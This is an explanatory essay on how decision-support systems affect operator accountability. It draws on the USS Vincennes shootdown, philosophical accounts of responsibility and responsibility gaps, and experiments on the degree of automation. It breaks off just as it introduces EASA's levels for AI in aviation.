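# How decision-support systems can extend an operator's perception and memory while the operator stays accountable

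## What is an operator asked to answer for when a machine helps to decide?

A decision-support system gathers, stores or analyses information, or recommends an action, but a person makes the decision. Armed forces and hospitals have used such systems for decades. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates the first ones to the 1970s, when they ran on complex decision trees; developers now mostly train them on large amounts of data. A current military system may pick out vehicles in a video feed, search intercepted radio traffic, draft a briefing or rank possible courses of action.

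The operator is the person who uses the system when making a decision and whose name goes on that decision, such as the radiologist who signs the report or the officer who gives the order to fire. Engineers and officials speak of a "human in the loop" when a process cannot finish without some act by the operator, whether an hour's deliberation or one press of a button. Offloading means handing a mental task, such as watching or remembering, to a device, which can be as simple as a shopping list or as complex as a radar.

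Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone entitled to ask, and to bear the consequences. It normally stays with the operator, however much of the work the machine does. An accident in 1988 shows why people want the machine's help and who has to explain the decision afterwards.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. All 290 people aboard died. The ship carried Aegis, the US Navy's most advanced system for tracking aircraft and directing missiles. The crew was fighting Iranian speedboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that military jets also used. They mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, and in the last minute some of them believed it was descending towards the ship, although it was climbing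 the whole time. About seven minutes passed between the first radar contact and the missiles' impact.

According to one widely repeated account, the display was to blame for the shootdown. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, wrote that the display did not show the rate of altitude change, so controllers in combat had to compare readings from different times and calculate the rate in their heads, on scratch pads or on a calculator. She took that detail from a 1989 magazine article. She also wrote that the accident investigation had traced the shootdown to an inadequate and overly complex display.

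The official record supports the first of these claims but not the second. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, lists what an operator saw on the small console read-out after selecting an aircraft: track number, course, speed, altitude, bearing, range and some identification data. The read-out did not show rate of climb, and the large screens that the captain and his senior officers watched could not show altitude in real time. Anyone who wanted the trend therefore had to remember an earlier altitude and compare it with the current one. But Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and he suspected "stress, task fixation, and unconscious distortion of data" in the crew. He added that the captain, William Rogers, might not have fired had he relied on the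 system alone. Fogarty did recommend that the navy consider showing altitude on the large screens, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested adding an "ascending" or "descending" indication.

The missing climb rate cannot be the whole explanation. Several operators remembered the aircraft at about 7,800 feet around the time of firing, when the system showed it above 12,000, a difference they could have seen without calculating a climb rate. Some may have been remembering the wreck, since Fogarty noted that the falling aircraft passed 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the missile hit. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, faulted the officer who advised Rogers on air threats for never glancing at the read-out directly in front of him. A junior operator, the tactical information coordinator, was calling out a descent, eventually shouting it, and the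 officer passed it on. The officer testified, "I reacted to people," meaning people he had worked with and thought reliable.

Why anyone believed the airliner was descending is still in dispute. Roberts (1992), in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, compared the stress theory with a rival one from a master's thesis by Kristen Dotterway, an air force captain. The airliner was first labelled track 4474, then became track 4131 when the system matched it with another ship's contact. On Dotterway's theory, the two aircraft's numbers had been swapped, so the crew were reading the altitude of a US Navy jet that was descending far away. Rogers quoted the navy's own medical team, who thought it highly implausible that five or more people, most of them experienced with the equipment, would all misperceive their displays in the same way. Roberts left the matter open. Cox (2018), writing in *The Fog of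 War* as director of the navy's history office, presented the number swap as fact, saying that Rogers asked about 4474 and received accurate information about the wrong aircraft.

Fogarty's own timeline gives some support to the swap. In the last few minutes, an operator briefly selected track number 4474 and got a contact 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. Two others later remembered the airliner flying at 445 and 450 knots, when its speed was about 380. Fogarty nevertheless ruled out a crossover of track numbers on the data link between the ships, and the similar speeds do not prove him wrong.

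On either theory, the crew could have used more help with watching and remembering, such as a trend arrow or a warning that a track number had been reassigned. Similar help might have prevented the F-14 label. Aircraft carry transponders that reply to a radar's query, and one kind of reply, Mode II, comes only from military aircraft. The identification supervisor's receiver picked up replies from a set distance, which he had to adjust by hand to follow a contact. He left it set near the airfield for almost 90 seconds, and it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. Fogarty recommended that the navy look for a way to make the setting follow the selected aircraft automatically. That seems right, since no one should have to remember to adjust it during a gun battle.

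More equipment did not guarantee a better judgment, though. The captain of the USS Sides, a nearby frigate with a much simpler system, tracked the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat. According to Cox, he kept this to himself because he assumed the Vincennes had better information.

The inquiry named four officers as parties, including Rogers. Rochlin (1990), in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*, explained that by long navy tradition the commanding officer alone is responsible for everything that happens on or to the ship. Rochlin thought the tradition had spoiled the inquiry, because the investigators asked whether Rogers was justified given what he had been told and put much less effort into finding out why that information was so wrong. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft, and called that "a matter for human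 judgment". Fogarty found no negligence and recommended no discipline, but Crist sent the air-warfare officer a letter of censure for passing on information he had not checked. Crowe objected, and the Secretary of Defense told Crist to withdraw the letter.

### Which part of the work the machine takes over

Machines can help people decide in very different ways, and *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a way to describe that help more exactly. As *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) restates it, the model divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying out the action. A machine can perform none, some or all of each stage.

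When doctors question whether further treatment can help a patient in intensive care, the decision and its execution involve four stages. In the first, someone collects blood pressure, breathing rate and laboratory results; a nurse can write them down, or monitors can send them directly to a computer. In the second, someone turns the figures into a prognosis, for which hospitals have a tool called APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation), which Cummings discusses. In the third, someone uses the prognosis to choose whether to continue or withdraw life support. In the fourth, someone switches the ventilator off or leaves it running.

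APACHE's designers meant it for consultation only and advised against a "closed loop", in which the output leads to the action with no person in between. Cummings worried that the loop could close in practice without anyone designing it to. If the tool has been right for years and the staff are overworked, its recommendation becomes the default, and the doctor decides only by not objecting. This would matter even with a very accurate tool, because APACHE is known for predicting outcomes for groups of patients, while the doctor has to decide about one patient.

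Perception belongs mostly to the first stage. Sensors and alarms extend what an operator can notice, although a system that highlights one contact among hundreds has already done some analysis in choosing it. Memory spans the first two stages, because storing a reading is part of acquisition but comparing it with a later one is analysis. Calculating a rate of climb, for example, requires comparing two remembered altitudes. The Vincennes's tapes recorded the airliner at 6,160 feet when it was 34 nautical miles away and at 12,370 feet when it was 12 miles away, a climb of about 280 feet for every mile it came closer. The tactical information coordinator was reporting a descent of 1,000 feet a mile. A machine can calculate this rate continuously and show it on the screen, and the navy later sponsored a similar display for air-defence crews. Analysis such as a prognosis or a threat rating belongs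 to the second stage but easily extends into the third, since labelling a contact "hostile" strongly suggests what to do next.

Memory is also useful after all four stages are over, because whoever has to justify a decision needs a record of it. The Vincennes's tapes preserved the airliner's altitude throughout, so the investigators could see the trend that the captain had lacked. But they could not recover what Rogers and his two senior officers had called up on their own consoles, and the ship did not tape its internal voice circuits, as Roberts notes. The inquiry therefore had to rely on the deciding officers' recollections of what they had looked at and heard, which was what they most needed to account for.

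Help at any stage can also cause mistakes that unaided work does not. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking other available information, leads to omission and commission errors. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not report it, as when a nurse overlooks a patient's falling oxygen because no alarm went off. A commission error is following a wrong output although other information contradicts it, as when a doctor goes by a hopeless prognosis although the patient is visibly recovering. How often operators make such mistakes depends partly on which stages the machine has taken over. If Fogarty was right, the Vincennes is a poor example of either error, since its officers believed their colleagues over a machine that had the altitude correct. If Dotterway was right, it comes closer to a commission error.

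### Five things that "responsible" can mean

Whether the captain of the Vincennes was responsible for the deaths depends on what kind of responsibility is meant. Douer and Meyer, following philosophers and lawyers, distinguish four kinds. Role responsibility is the set of duties that comes with a post. Causal responsibility is how much a person's own contribution determined the decision or its outcome. Moral responsibility concerns whether the person deserves praise or blame, and legal liability concerns whether the law can punish them or make them pay. Accountability is separate from these and is the duty to explain one's actions and accept the consequences. A person can fulfil that duty completely and turn out to have done nothing wrong, which was roughly Captain Rogers's position after the inquiry.

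Usually the five occur together, and nobody needs to tell them apart. Suppose, though, that the hospital's software has filed another patient's blood results under the name of the patient in intensive care, and the tool computes a hopeless prognosis from them. The doctor on night duty, who can see the prognosis but not the results behind it, withdraws treatment. She has full role responsibility, because the decision is part of her job. Her causal responsibility is slight, because the decisive mistake happened before her shift and almost any competent colleague would have done the same with the same information. How much moral blame she deserves depends on whether she had reason to doubt the prognosis and a way to check it. Liability might fall on her, the hospital, the supplier or all of them. She is also the one the family will ask for an explanation. She can tell them only that she relied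 on the prognosis, which explains her decision but does little to justify it.

Real cases are less clear, especially about causes. Rogers turned the firing key himself, so his part in causing the outcome was not small. But the two senior officers who reviewed the US Department of Defense inquiry disagreed about how much the false altitude reports had contributed. Crist thought the last report may have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because many other signs pointed to an attack and only seconds were left.

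The night doctor's problem is a general one. Douer and Meyer describe a gap between an operator's duties and the operator's actual influence, which can arise in three ways. The operator may have the duty without the authority to act on it. The operator may have the authority, but the system is so opaque that the operator cannot tell when to use it. The third way is easier to miss because the formal arrangement looks sound. A doctor may be free to overrule the tool for any patient, but if her own evidence is much weaker than the tool's, she will seldom have good grounds to do so, and a year's results will look much the same with or without her. Putting a human in the loop closes none of these gaps, because the human may still have to decide, in Douer and Meyer's words, "based exclusively on input from automated functions that one cannot evaluate independently".

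An operator's formal duties do not change when a machine helps to decide. The captain still commands and the doctor still signs. These duties assume that the operator knows the case and has the power to determine its outcome, but decision support can take away both.

A decision-support system can inform an operator without taking over the decision. An "ascending" tag on the large screens would have given Rogers a fact he badly needed and left the choice to him. If the screens had instead read "hostile, engage", his formal duty would have been the same, but most of the decision would have been made before he looked up.

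## What must an operator know and control to be fairly held to account?

"I couldn't help it" and "I couldn't have known" are accepted as excuses almost everywhere. Philosophers have turned them into two conditions for fairly holding someone morally responsible for a harm. The control condition requires that the person could choose freely among real alternatives. The knowledge condition, often called the epistemic condition, requires that the person knew the relevant facts or should at least have been able to foresee what might happen. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) adds that the person's action must have caused the harm, and gives two cases in which causing it is not enough. A train driver is not responsible for the death of a motorist who crosses the line illegally, and a hotel guest who turns on a light is not responsible for the short circuit that follows.

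An inquiry can demand an explanation from a commander such as Captain Rogers even if he meets neither condition. The conditions matter later, when others decide whether he deserves blame.

### Four claims reviewers

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, asked when a person who oversees an AI system can reduce its risks. They answered that the person needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power and self-control are forms of control, epistemic access is knowledge, and fitting intentions are a further condition. Someone can meet some of these conditions but not others. This could happen at an insurance company where software scores every claim for likely fraud and a reviewer decides whether to pay.

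Causal power is the ability to change the system or its effects. Suppose the first reviewer notices that the software has misread an invoice and marks the claim as genuine, but the payment system ignores her mark whenever the score is above 80. Although she is alert, well informed and conscientious, she cannot change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option, like a stop button that does not work. A working button that halts a whole production line at great expense is unattractive, but it is still a real option.

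Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to decide what to do. That includes knowing what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how to intervene and what would happen then. The knowledge need not be perfect, but the second reviewer has too little to do her job. Although her override works, her screen shows only the score. She cannot open the invoice, and nobody has told her how often a score of 85 is wrong.

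Self-control means being able to decide on any available course and carry it through. The third reviewer has the whole file and a working override, but she is in the eleventh hour of her shift and every score so far has been right. She looks at the misread invoice and does not take it in. Sterz and colleagues count severe lack of sleep and a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders as threats to self-control. They do not think haste alone removes self-control, since someone who slams the stop button just before a robot injures a worker has made a real decision.

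Fitting intentions are those that suit the role, which for a reviewer means wanting to catch mistakes. The fourth reviewer has everything the others lacked, but the company pays her by the file, so she accepts every score to finish early.

Only the fourth reviewer has no excuse. According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and their intentions then determine whether the oversight does any good. The reviewer's employer may share the blame for how it paid her, but she could still have read the file.

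The definitions leave two difficulties. First, how much power or knowledge is "sufficient" depends on the context, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the amount open. Second, they define access as knowledge the person has. Read literally, this means that a reviewer who could open the invoice with one click but never does would lack access, and so escape responsibility. So would the air-warfare officer on the Vincennes, who never glanced at the read-out in front of him. It makes more sense to treat access as the ability to find out. Philosophers disagree about whether a fact stored in a device is something its user already knows, but a user who can retrieve it in time has access to it either way.

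### The responsibility gap

For ordinary machines, the operating manual settles many disputes about control. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, explained that the manual describes what a machine will do, and that people who use the machine as described accept responsibility for the results. Someone who burns down the house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode. Sometimes nobody is held responsible. If a Mars rover falls into a hole while a technician on Earth is steering it through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, society bears the loss.

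Machines that keep learning while in use upset this arrangement, because nobody can write an accurate manual for them. Matthias imagined a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The system has changed its own settings since delivery, and because it learns by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable. A responsibility gap is a case like this, in which a machine's action causes harm and nobody had enough control over the machine to be fairly held responsible.

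Matthias thought that the responsibility gap would often remain even when a decision-support system leaves the final act to a person. One of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, meant for rural areas without an experienced pathologist. Requiring an expert to confirm each diagnosis would settle who is responsible, but it would defeat the program's purpose. More generally, he held that people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do. The operator of such a machine can approve a decision without being able to check it, a problem that Douer and Meyer also describe.

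### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that a person can keep control of a system without directing each step. They propose two necessary conditions for this control and apply both to the whole arrangement of people and machines.

The tracking condition requires that the system respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation, so that its behaviour would change if the relevant facts or reasons did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. Most of the wolves stood in snow, and the program was detecting the snow. It did well until it was shown a husky in snow. An operator who knows only the success rate of such a tool cannot foresee that error.

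The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly praise or blame them for those effects. Reliance on computers can weaken this sense of responsibility. The name comes from an older idea that moral responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash, but is still responsible because they chose to drink.

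Airliners carry collision-avoidance systems that pilots normally obey in an emergency but may override. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that pilots have a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, whether the cockpit will let them do what they ought to do. Pilots who skip this check and later cannot avoid a collision may be responsible for it, even if they could have done nothing in the final seconds. Designers also have a duty to make such checks possible without undue difficulty. If the pilot did everything reasonable and the design was at fault, the designers are responsible.

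Tracing can also fail completely when one person has the technical understanding and another has the sense of responsibility. Suppose the supplier of a prognosis tool knows it does badly with patients transferred from other hospitals, but assumes doctors will allow for this. The doctors accept that the decision is theirs, but have never heard of the problem. Neither side is malicious, but each meets only half of the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders, and call it a responsibility gap.

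### Answering for the choice to rely

Other philosophers deny that uncertainty about a machine creates a gap. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) applies the ordinary standard for medical decisions, which is whether the information available justified the doctor's choice. A doctor may not know exactly how an AI tool will perform for a particular patient, but others can still judge whether relying on it was reasonable. This seems a good reply to Matthias's dismissal of statistical assurances. He argued that knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best does not rule out an error by the next one. But doctors prescribe drugs that they know will fail some patients, and their colleagues can still judge whether a prescription was sensible.

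*The Start Button Problem* (2025) similarly concludes that the person who starts a system remains responsible, because nothing would have happened without that person's decision. This causal argument fits a commander who launches a weapon better than it fits most users of decision support, because a hospital usually switches the tool on long before a particular doctor consults it. Pressing a button, like turning on a hotel light, also does not by itself satisfy the knowledge condition.

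Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, bases accountability more on a person's role. He argues that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harms of that type, even if they did nothing wrong. He borrows an example from Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver, through bad luck, runs over a child. The driver deserves no blame, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an explanation, even if it is only that he did his best and could not have prevented it. Kiener expects too many answerable people rather than a gap in responsibility. An engineer and a user who jointly cause a crash must each answer for all of it, because each person's responsibility does not shrink as more people become involved.

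Someone who could not foresee a particular danger may still have had a chance to guard against dangers of that kind. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) use this distinction in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* to answer the objection that nobody can respond to a danger they could not foresee. A driver who hits a child may have had no chance to react to that child, but he had an earlier chance to take precautions against accidents in general, such as checking his brakes. The paper is about people who delegate work to AI agents, but the distinction also applies to an operator who can learn a tool's limits before using it.

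The two sides are partly talking about different things. Matthias wrote that responsibility can mean either having to explain oneself or being open to blame and similar reactions. Kiener makes a good case that someone can always be asked to explain. But in some cases everyone took reasonable care and nobody deserves blame. Such cases existed before computers, and Matthias himself accepted one, the rover in the sandstorm. A large and growing share of harm for which nobody deserves blame would be new.

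### The doctor who could not have known and the doctor who could have asked

The night doctor described earlier withdrew treatment because of a prognosis based on another patient's blood results. In one version, nothing at the bedside contradicts the prognosis, the system gives her no way to see the results, and the hospital's own tests have found the tool reliable. In another, a nurse mentions that the patient seems stronger than yesterday, but the doctor doesn't ring the laboratory, which answers its telephone all night.

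The first doctor still has to answer to the family. Baum and colleagues distinguish two answers she might give. A justification denies that she did anything wrong, while an excuse admits a wrong but gives a reason not to blame her. She was justified in relying on the prognosis, given the information she had. Withdrawing treatment from a patient who might have recovered was a terrible mistake, but she has an excuse, because she did not know this and could not have found out. Blaming her anyway would make her a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a failure of the wider system.

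The second doctor was just as ignorant when she withdrew treatment, but that was because she had chosen not to make a call. Beckers's formal definition of the knowledge condition is based on what the agent believed about the alternatives. That may suit the AI systems it was designed for, but it would be too lenient for a doctor who never stopped to wonder. A fair test must also include what she would have learned by asking.

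But asking has to be a real option. If each call takes half an hour and she has forty patients, she cannot check every prognosis, and much of the responsibility passes to whoever arranged the shift. The first doctor's position is also weaker if she has known for months that the screen hides the blood results, because someone may reasonably ask why she trusted it with a decision about life support. If she complained and the hospital ignored her, she did what the pilot's duty to check requires, and the hospital has to explain why it kept the system.

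### Outcomes and reliance

When a patient dies, the family will want to know why, but a colleague reviewing the case may ask what the doctor knew about the decision-support tool, what else she looked at and what would have changed her mind. Her answers can be good or bad whatever the outcome. Two doctors may follow the same doubtful prognosis from the tool with equal carelessness, and one patient may survive because a relative insists on another day of treatment. Both doctors relied on the tool badly, even though only one has to explain a death.

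The Vincennes inquiry dealt with both questions, although the disputed source was a colleague rather than a machine. Rogers had to answer for the outcome, and General Crist's letter of censure was about the air-warfare officer's reliance on unchecked reports.

Accountability can be too easy to satisfy if doctors have to justify only their reliance on a tool. When a tool is far more accurate than its users, following it is nearly always reasonable, so every doctor can answer that the tool is usually right. That answer may be true, but it includes nothing about the patient. It is then better to ask why the hospital chose the tool and what it did to find the cases in which the tool fails. The people who bought the tool can answer those questions better than the doctor on duty.

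Suppliers can also conveniently claim that their product only provides information. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026), which examines a recruiting tool, describes how such a statement can promote human oversight while also pushing responsibility onto the recruiter. It argues that a supplier whose information shapes the decision cannot be fully free of responsibility for the result, and suggests that suppliers could instead accept responsibility for specific parts of the process. For example, a supplier might vouch for the accuracy of a candidate's summary and leave the choice of candidate to the recruiter.

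### Who is entitled to ask

The officers of the Vincennes explained themselves to their superiors. Much accountability at work is similar, with operators answering to a manager or an inspector. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that research on oversight wrongly centres on whether the judge, doctor or caseworker exercises sound judgment with AI support, and neglects whether the person subject to that judgment can understand it, question it and help to reshape it.

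The four conditions support this criticism, because affected people appear in them mainly as interests that a well-meaning overseer should consider. The insurance company could give its reviewer real power, full information, reasonable hours and good reason to care, and still send claimants a letter saying only "refused". But the criticism does not apply to all of the literature. In Kiener's example, the child's parents are entitled to an answer. Baum and colleagues add that people keep this entitlement even when nobody can reconstruct how the machine reached its output, so the hospital cannot refuse to answer the parents on the ground that the software is hard to explain.

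Letting affected people ask questions before the decision is final has a practical benefit, because they often know things that the operator does not. A claimant can see at once that the software has misread the invoice, and a relative may have noticed the patient responding. Their questions can restore some of the operator's access to relevant facts that the system took away.

### What handing over each task does to the four conditions

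The same feature can strengthen one condition and weaken another. Sterz and colleagues, for example, say that preselecting outputs for review usually improves epistemic access, because a person with fewer cases can examine each one better. But that person never sees the cases the machine leaves out. The table applies the four conditions to the three kinds of work that operators hand over. Its entries are inferences from the definitions and examples above, and only experiments can establish how large the effects are.

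| Task handed over | Causal power | Epistemic access | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Perception** (the machine watches and alerts) | The operator can act on what the machine reports, but has no occasion to act on what it misses. | Improves for what the machine detects. Worsens for what it filters out, unless the operator can still see the original scene or data. | The operator tires less from constant watching, but long quiet periods let attention drift. | Changes little at first. After months without a miss, the operator may stop caring about checks. |
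| **Memory** (the machine stores and retrieves) | Usually stays the same, if the record arrives while the operator can still act. | Improves if the operator can find the right record in time. Worsens if a record is wrong and nobody remembers enough to notice. | Leaves more attention for the decision itself. | A record of what the operator consulted may encourage care, or work done mainly to look good in the record. |
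| **Analysis** (the machine interprets, predicts or recommends) | Stays the same on paper. Weakens if the recommendation becomes the default and objecting takes effort. | Improves if the operator can inspect the evidence and knows the tool's error rate. Worsens if only the conclusion appears. | The operator may settle on the machine's answer before thinking the case through. | Agreeing becomes the easiest way to finish, and the operator may come to see agreement as the job. |

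## How much can a machine take over before operators stop catching its failures?

The degree of automation is how many stages of a task a machine performs, and how much of each. An alarm that names the fault has a higher degree of automation than one that only sounds, and an alarm that also advises on the repair has a higher degree still. The definition does not rank two machines when each does more of a different stage. For example, one machine might diagnose a patient completely and suggest no treatment, while another lists a few treatments and leaves the diagnosis to the doctor.

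As the degree of automation rises, people are expected to perform better while the machine works and worse when it fails. Christopher Wickens and other engineering psychologists call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

### A fault in a space capsule

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch tested the idea on 56 engineering students, who looked after a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a valve jammed or a sensor broke, a student had to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand during the one-minute repair. Some students worked unaided. Others had an aid that diagnosed the fault, one that also listed the actions to take, or one that carried out those actions itself once the student had confirmed the plan.

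All three aids improved performance and made the work feel easier. When the aids broke down, only the students whose aid had carried out the repairs had particular trouble going back to manual work. Wrong diagnoses were a problem with every aid. Students could check most diagnoses by opening two to four readings, but some students did not check fully, even when their aid only diagnosed.

When a machine breaks down, the failure is obvious, and the operator needs enough skill and knowledge to carry on alone. But a wrong diagnosis looks just like a right one, so the operator has to suspect it before any skill can help. Research on automation often calls both "failure", which makes its results easy to misread.

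### What 18 experiments found

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled the results of this experiment and 17 others in a meta-analysis. Few of the experimenters had reported how large their effects were, so the team used rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with unaided work at the bottom. They then ranked the same conditions by result, giving the same rank to conditions that did not differ significantly.

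They calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau, from the two orders. It compares the conditions two at a time and counts how often the more automated one also has the higher result. The correlation is 1 if this always happens, −1 if the opposite always happens, and 0 if the two balance. If the most automated of three conditions beats the other two, which tie, the correlation is 0.82 whether the winning margin is 2% or 50%. An average of 0.51 therefore means that more automation usually went with better results, but it doesn't measure how much better they were.

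| What the experimenters measured | Average correlation with degree of automation | How the experiments divided |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 0.51 | 12 better with more automation, 3 unchanged, 1 worse |
| Manual work after a breakdown | −0.34 | 1 better, 3 more or less unchanged, 5 worse |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 2 better, 4 unchanged, 5 worse |

The benefit for routine work is the best supported of these results. The evidence about failures comes from fewer experiments, and their results vary more. Measures of manual work after a breakdown also cover only obvious failures. Situation awareness, which is knowing what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next, is a closer measure of whether operators catch a wrong output. Onnasch and colleagues counted mistakes such as following wrong advice as signs of poor awareness. But the correlation with situation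 awareness was only just statistically significant.

A hospital also cannot use rankings to determine whether the trade is worth making. Suppose a tool's recommendations prevent 20 mistakes in every 1,000 cases where it is right and cause 300 extra mistakes in every 1,000 cases where it is wrong. The hospital will make fewer mistakes overall as long as the tool is wrong in fewer than one case in 16. If it is wrong in one case in 100, the hospital should clearly use it. But the doctor may have to explain a case where the tool was wrong and she would have done better alone.

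### From diagnosis to advice

Six of the experiments compared aids that analyse information with aids that also select an action. In these, the amount of automation had a correlation of 0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with manual performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that harm becomes most likely when a machine moves from analysing information to selecting actions. They found no safe amount of automation below that point, since each increase seemed to bring some risk. They advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery from a breakdown is a serious concern.

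The researchers attributed the result to the generation effect, which is people's tendency to remember what they produce themselves better than what they only read. Students who have to choose a repair must think about which valve is stuck and what is happening to the oxygen, while students who only approve a repair can skip this and will not have the knowledge ready when the aid stops working.

The explanation is plausible, but the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured manual work after a breakdown, and Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch ran both. In their 2012 experiment, manual work suffered only when the aid had carried out the actions, one stage later than the proposed line.

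A 2001 experiment with pilots by Sarter and Schroeder gives the line better support. As Manzey and colleagues describe it, one aid showed the pilots whether ice had formed on the wings or on the tailplane, and another also recommended a response. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong the pilots did worse than with no aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movements that something did not fit. The pilots did worse still when the wrong information came with a recommendation.

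Lorenz and colleagues found a result in the other direction when they compared an aid that recommended repairs with one that carried them out unless the operator objected in time. People with the second aid recovered better from a breakdown, apparently because they spent the waiting time checking the diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues warn that differences in time pressure and practice make this result hard to interpret. Still, it suggests that what operators do while the machine works may matter more than the machine's place on the scale.

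Even the aid that only diagnosed the ice left little choice to a trained pilot who believed it, because ice on the wings and ice on the tailplane call for different responses. If the generation effect is the right explanation, the distinction between analysis and action should matter most when a diagnosis leaves several reasonable actions open.

### Students and nuclear operators

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study control rooms, doubt that any of this carries over to complex workplaces. In their 2018 paper *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. More automation improved routine performance in one of the four experiments, made no difference in two and worsened it in one. Only the one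 with air traffic controllers tested manual work after a breakdown, and it found no effect.

They added that people who run complex systems have often found the idea of automation levels unhelpful. Several airlines began with fixed levels of cockpit automation but later dropped them, because pilots switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in many different combinations.

Jamieson and Skraaning are right that few professionals took part. But their table, following the meta-analysis, records only that routine performance improved in the icing experiment. It omits that the pilots made worse decisions when the aid was wrong, which is the best evidence of the trade-off among professionals.

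Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then tested licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Neither their workload nor their handling of failures changed as expected.

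Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied with five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). The most serious is that the failure was in the plant, where a valve would not close, while the computer support kept working. Better support ought to help a crew deal with a stuck valve, so the experiment cannot show what happens when the support itself fails or misleads the crew.

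The other objections concern measurement. The experiment did not measure routine performance, and it may have had too few crews to detect a difference. The awareness test covered which readings mattered, but a crew in trouble needs to know what the readings are. Jamieson and Skraaning also gave little weight to the crews' own ratings, which suggested that more automation left them more out of touch. They replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept to their sceptical conclusion.

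The objection about the valve seems right, and it makes the experiment much weaker evidence against the lumberjack effect, but evidence for the effect is still missing. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex workplaces. Anyone who relies on the 2014 correlations in a control room is assuming that its crews will behave like students with a few hours' training.

### Two tests from 2025

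Recent experiments have separated information from advice more carefully. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025), 142 students chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. The system recommended a vehicle for half of the missions, and it was right 82.5% of the time. Two thirds of the students also saw bar charts of how the system had scored each vehicle, and after every choice they had to judge whether those charts contained an error.

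With recommendations, the students chose correctly in 89% of missions, compared with 85% without them. They also did better than the system on its own. Their accuracy in judging the charts fell slightly, from 94% to 93%, which is less than one extra mistake in a block of 60 missions.

This is the predicted trade-off, but the downside is tiny. It might well be larger at work, because the students had to look for errors every time and learned after every mission whether they had been right, while a claims reviewer may never hear about an error she missed.

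*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 clinicians who treat badly injured patients. They had to decide under time pressure whether a child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery in 12 simulated cases. A display either just organised the patient's findings as they came in, or also gave a recommendation at the end. A quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

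The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with recommendations as with no display. Organised findings alone did not clearly improve decisions, although the difference between the two displays was not statistically significant either. Wrong recommendations did little harm. Clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in only two of the 71 decisions they were still working on when a wrong recommendation appeared. In another six, they had not yet answered and then chose wrongly.

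Most of the clinicians had decided before they received the advice, which probably protected them because they had already done the thinking that the generation effect requires. In both experiments, the system went beyond supporting perception and memory to recommend decisions, and its recommendations helped on balance. Neither experiment included a system failure, so the results don't address the older concern that operators may recover poorly from one.

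### Where the European aviation regulator draws the line

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems into four levels by their relationship with the person using them. It set out these levels in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The last column of the table below applies them to ice on an aircraft.

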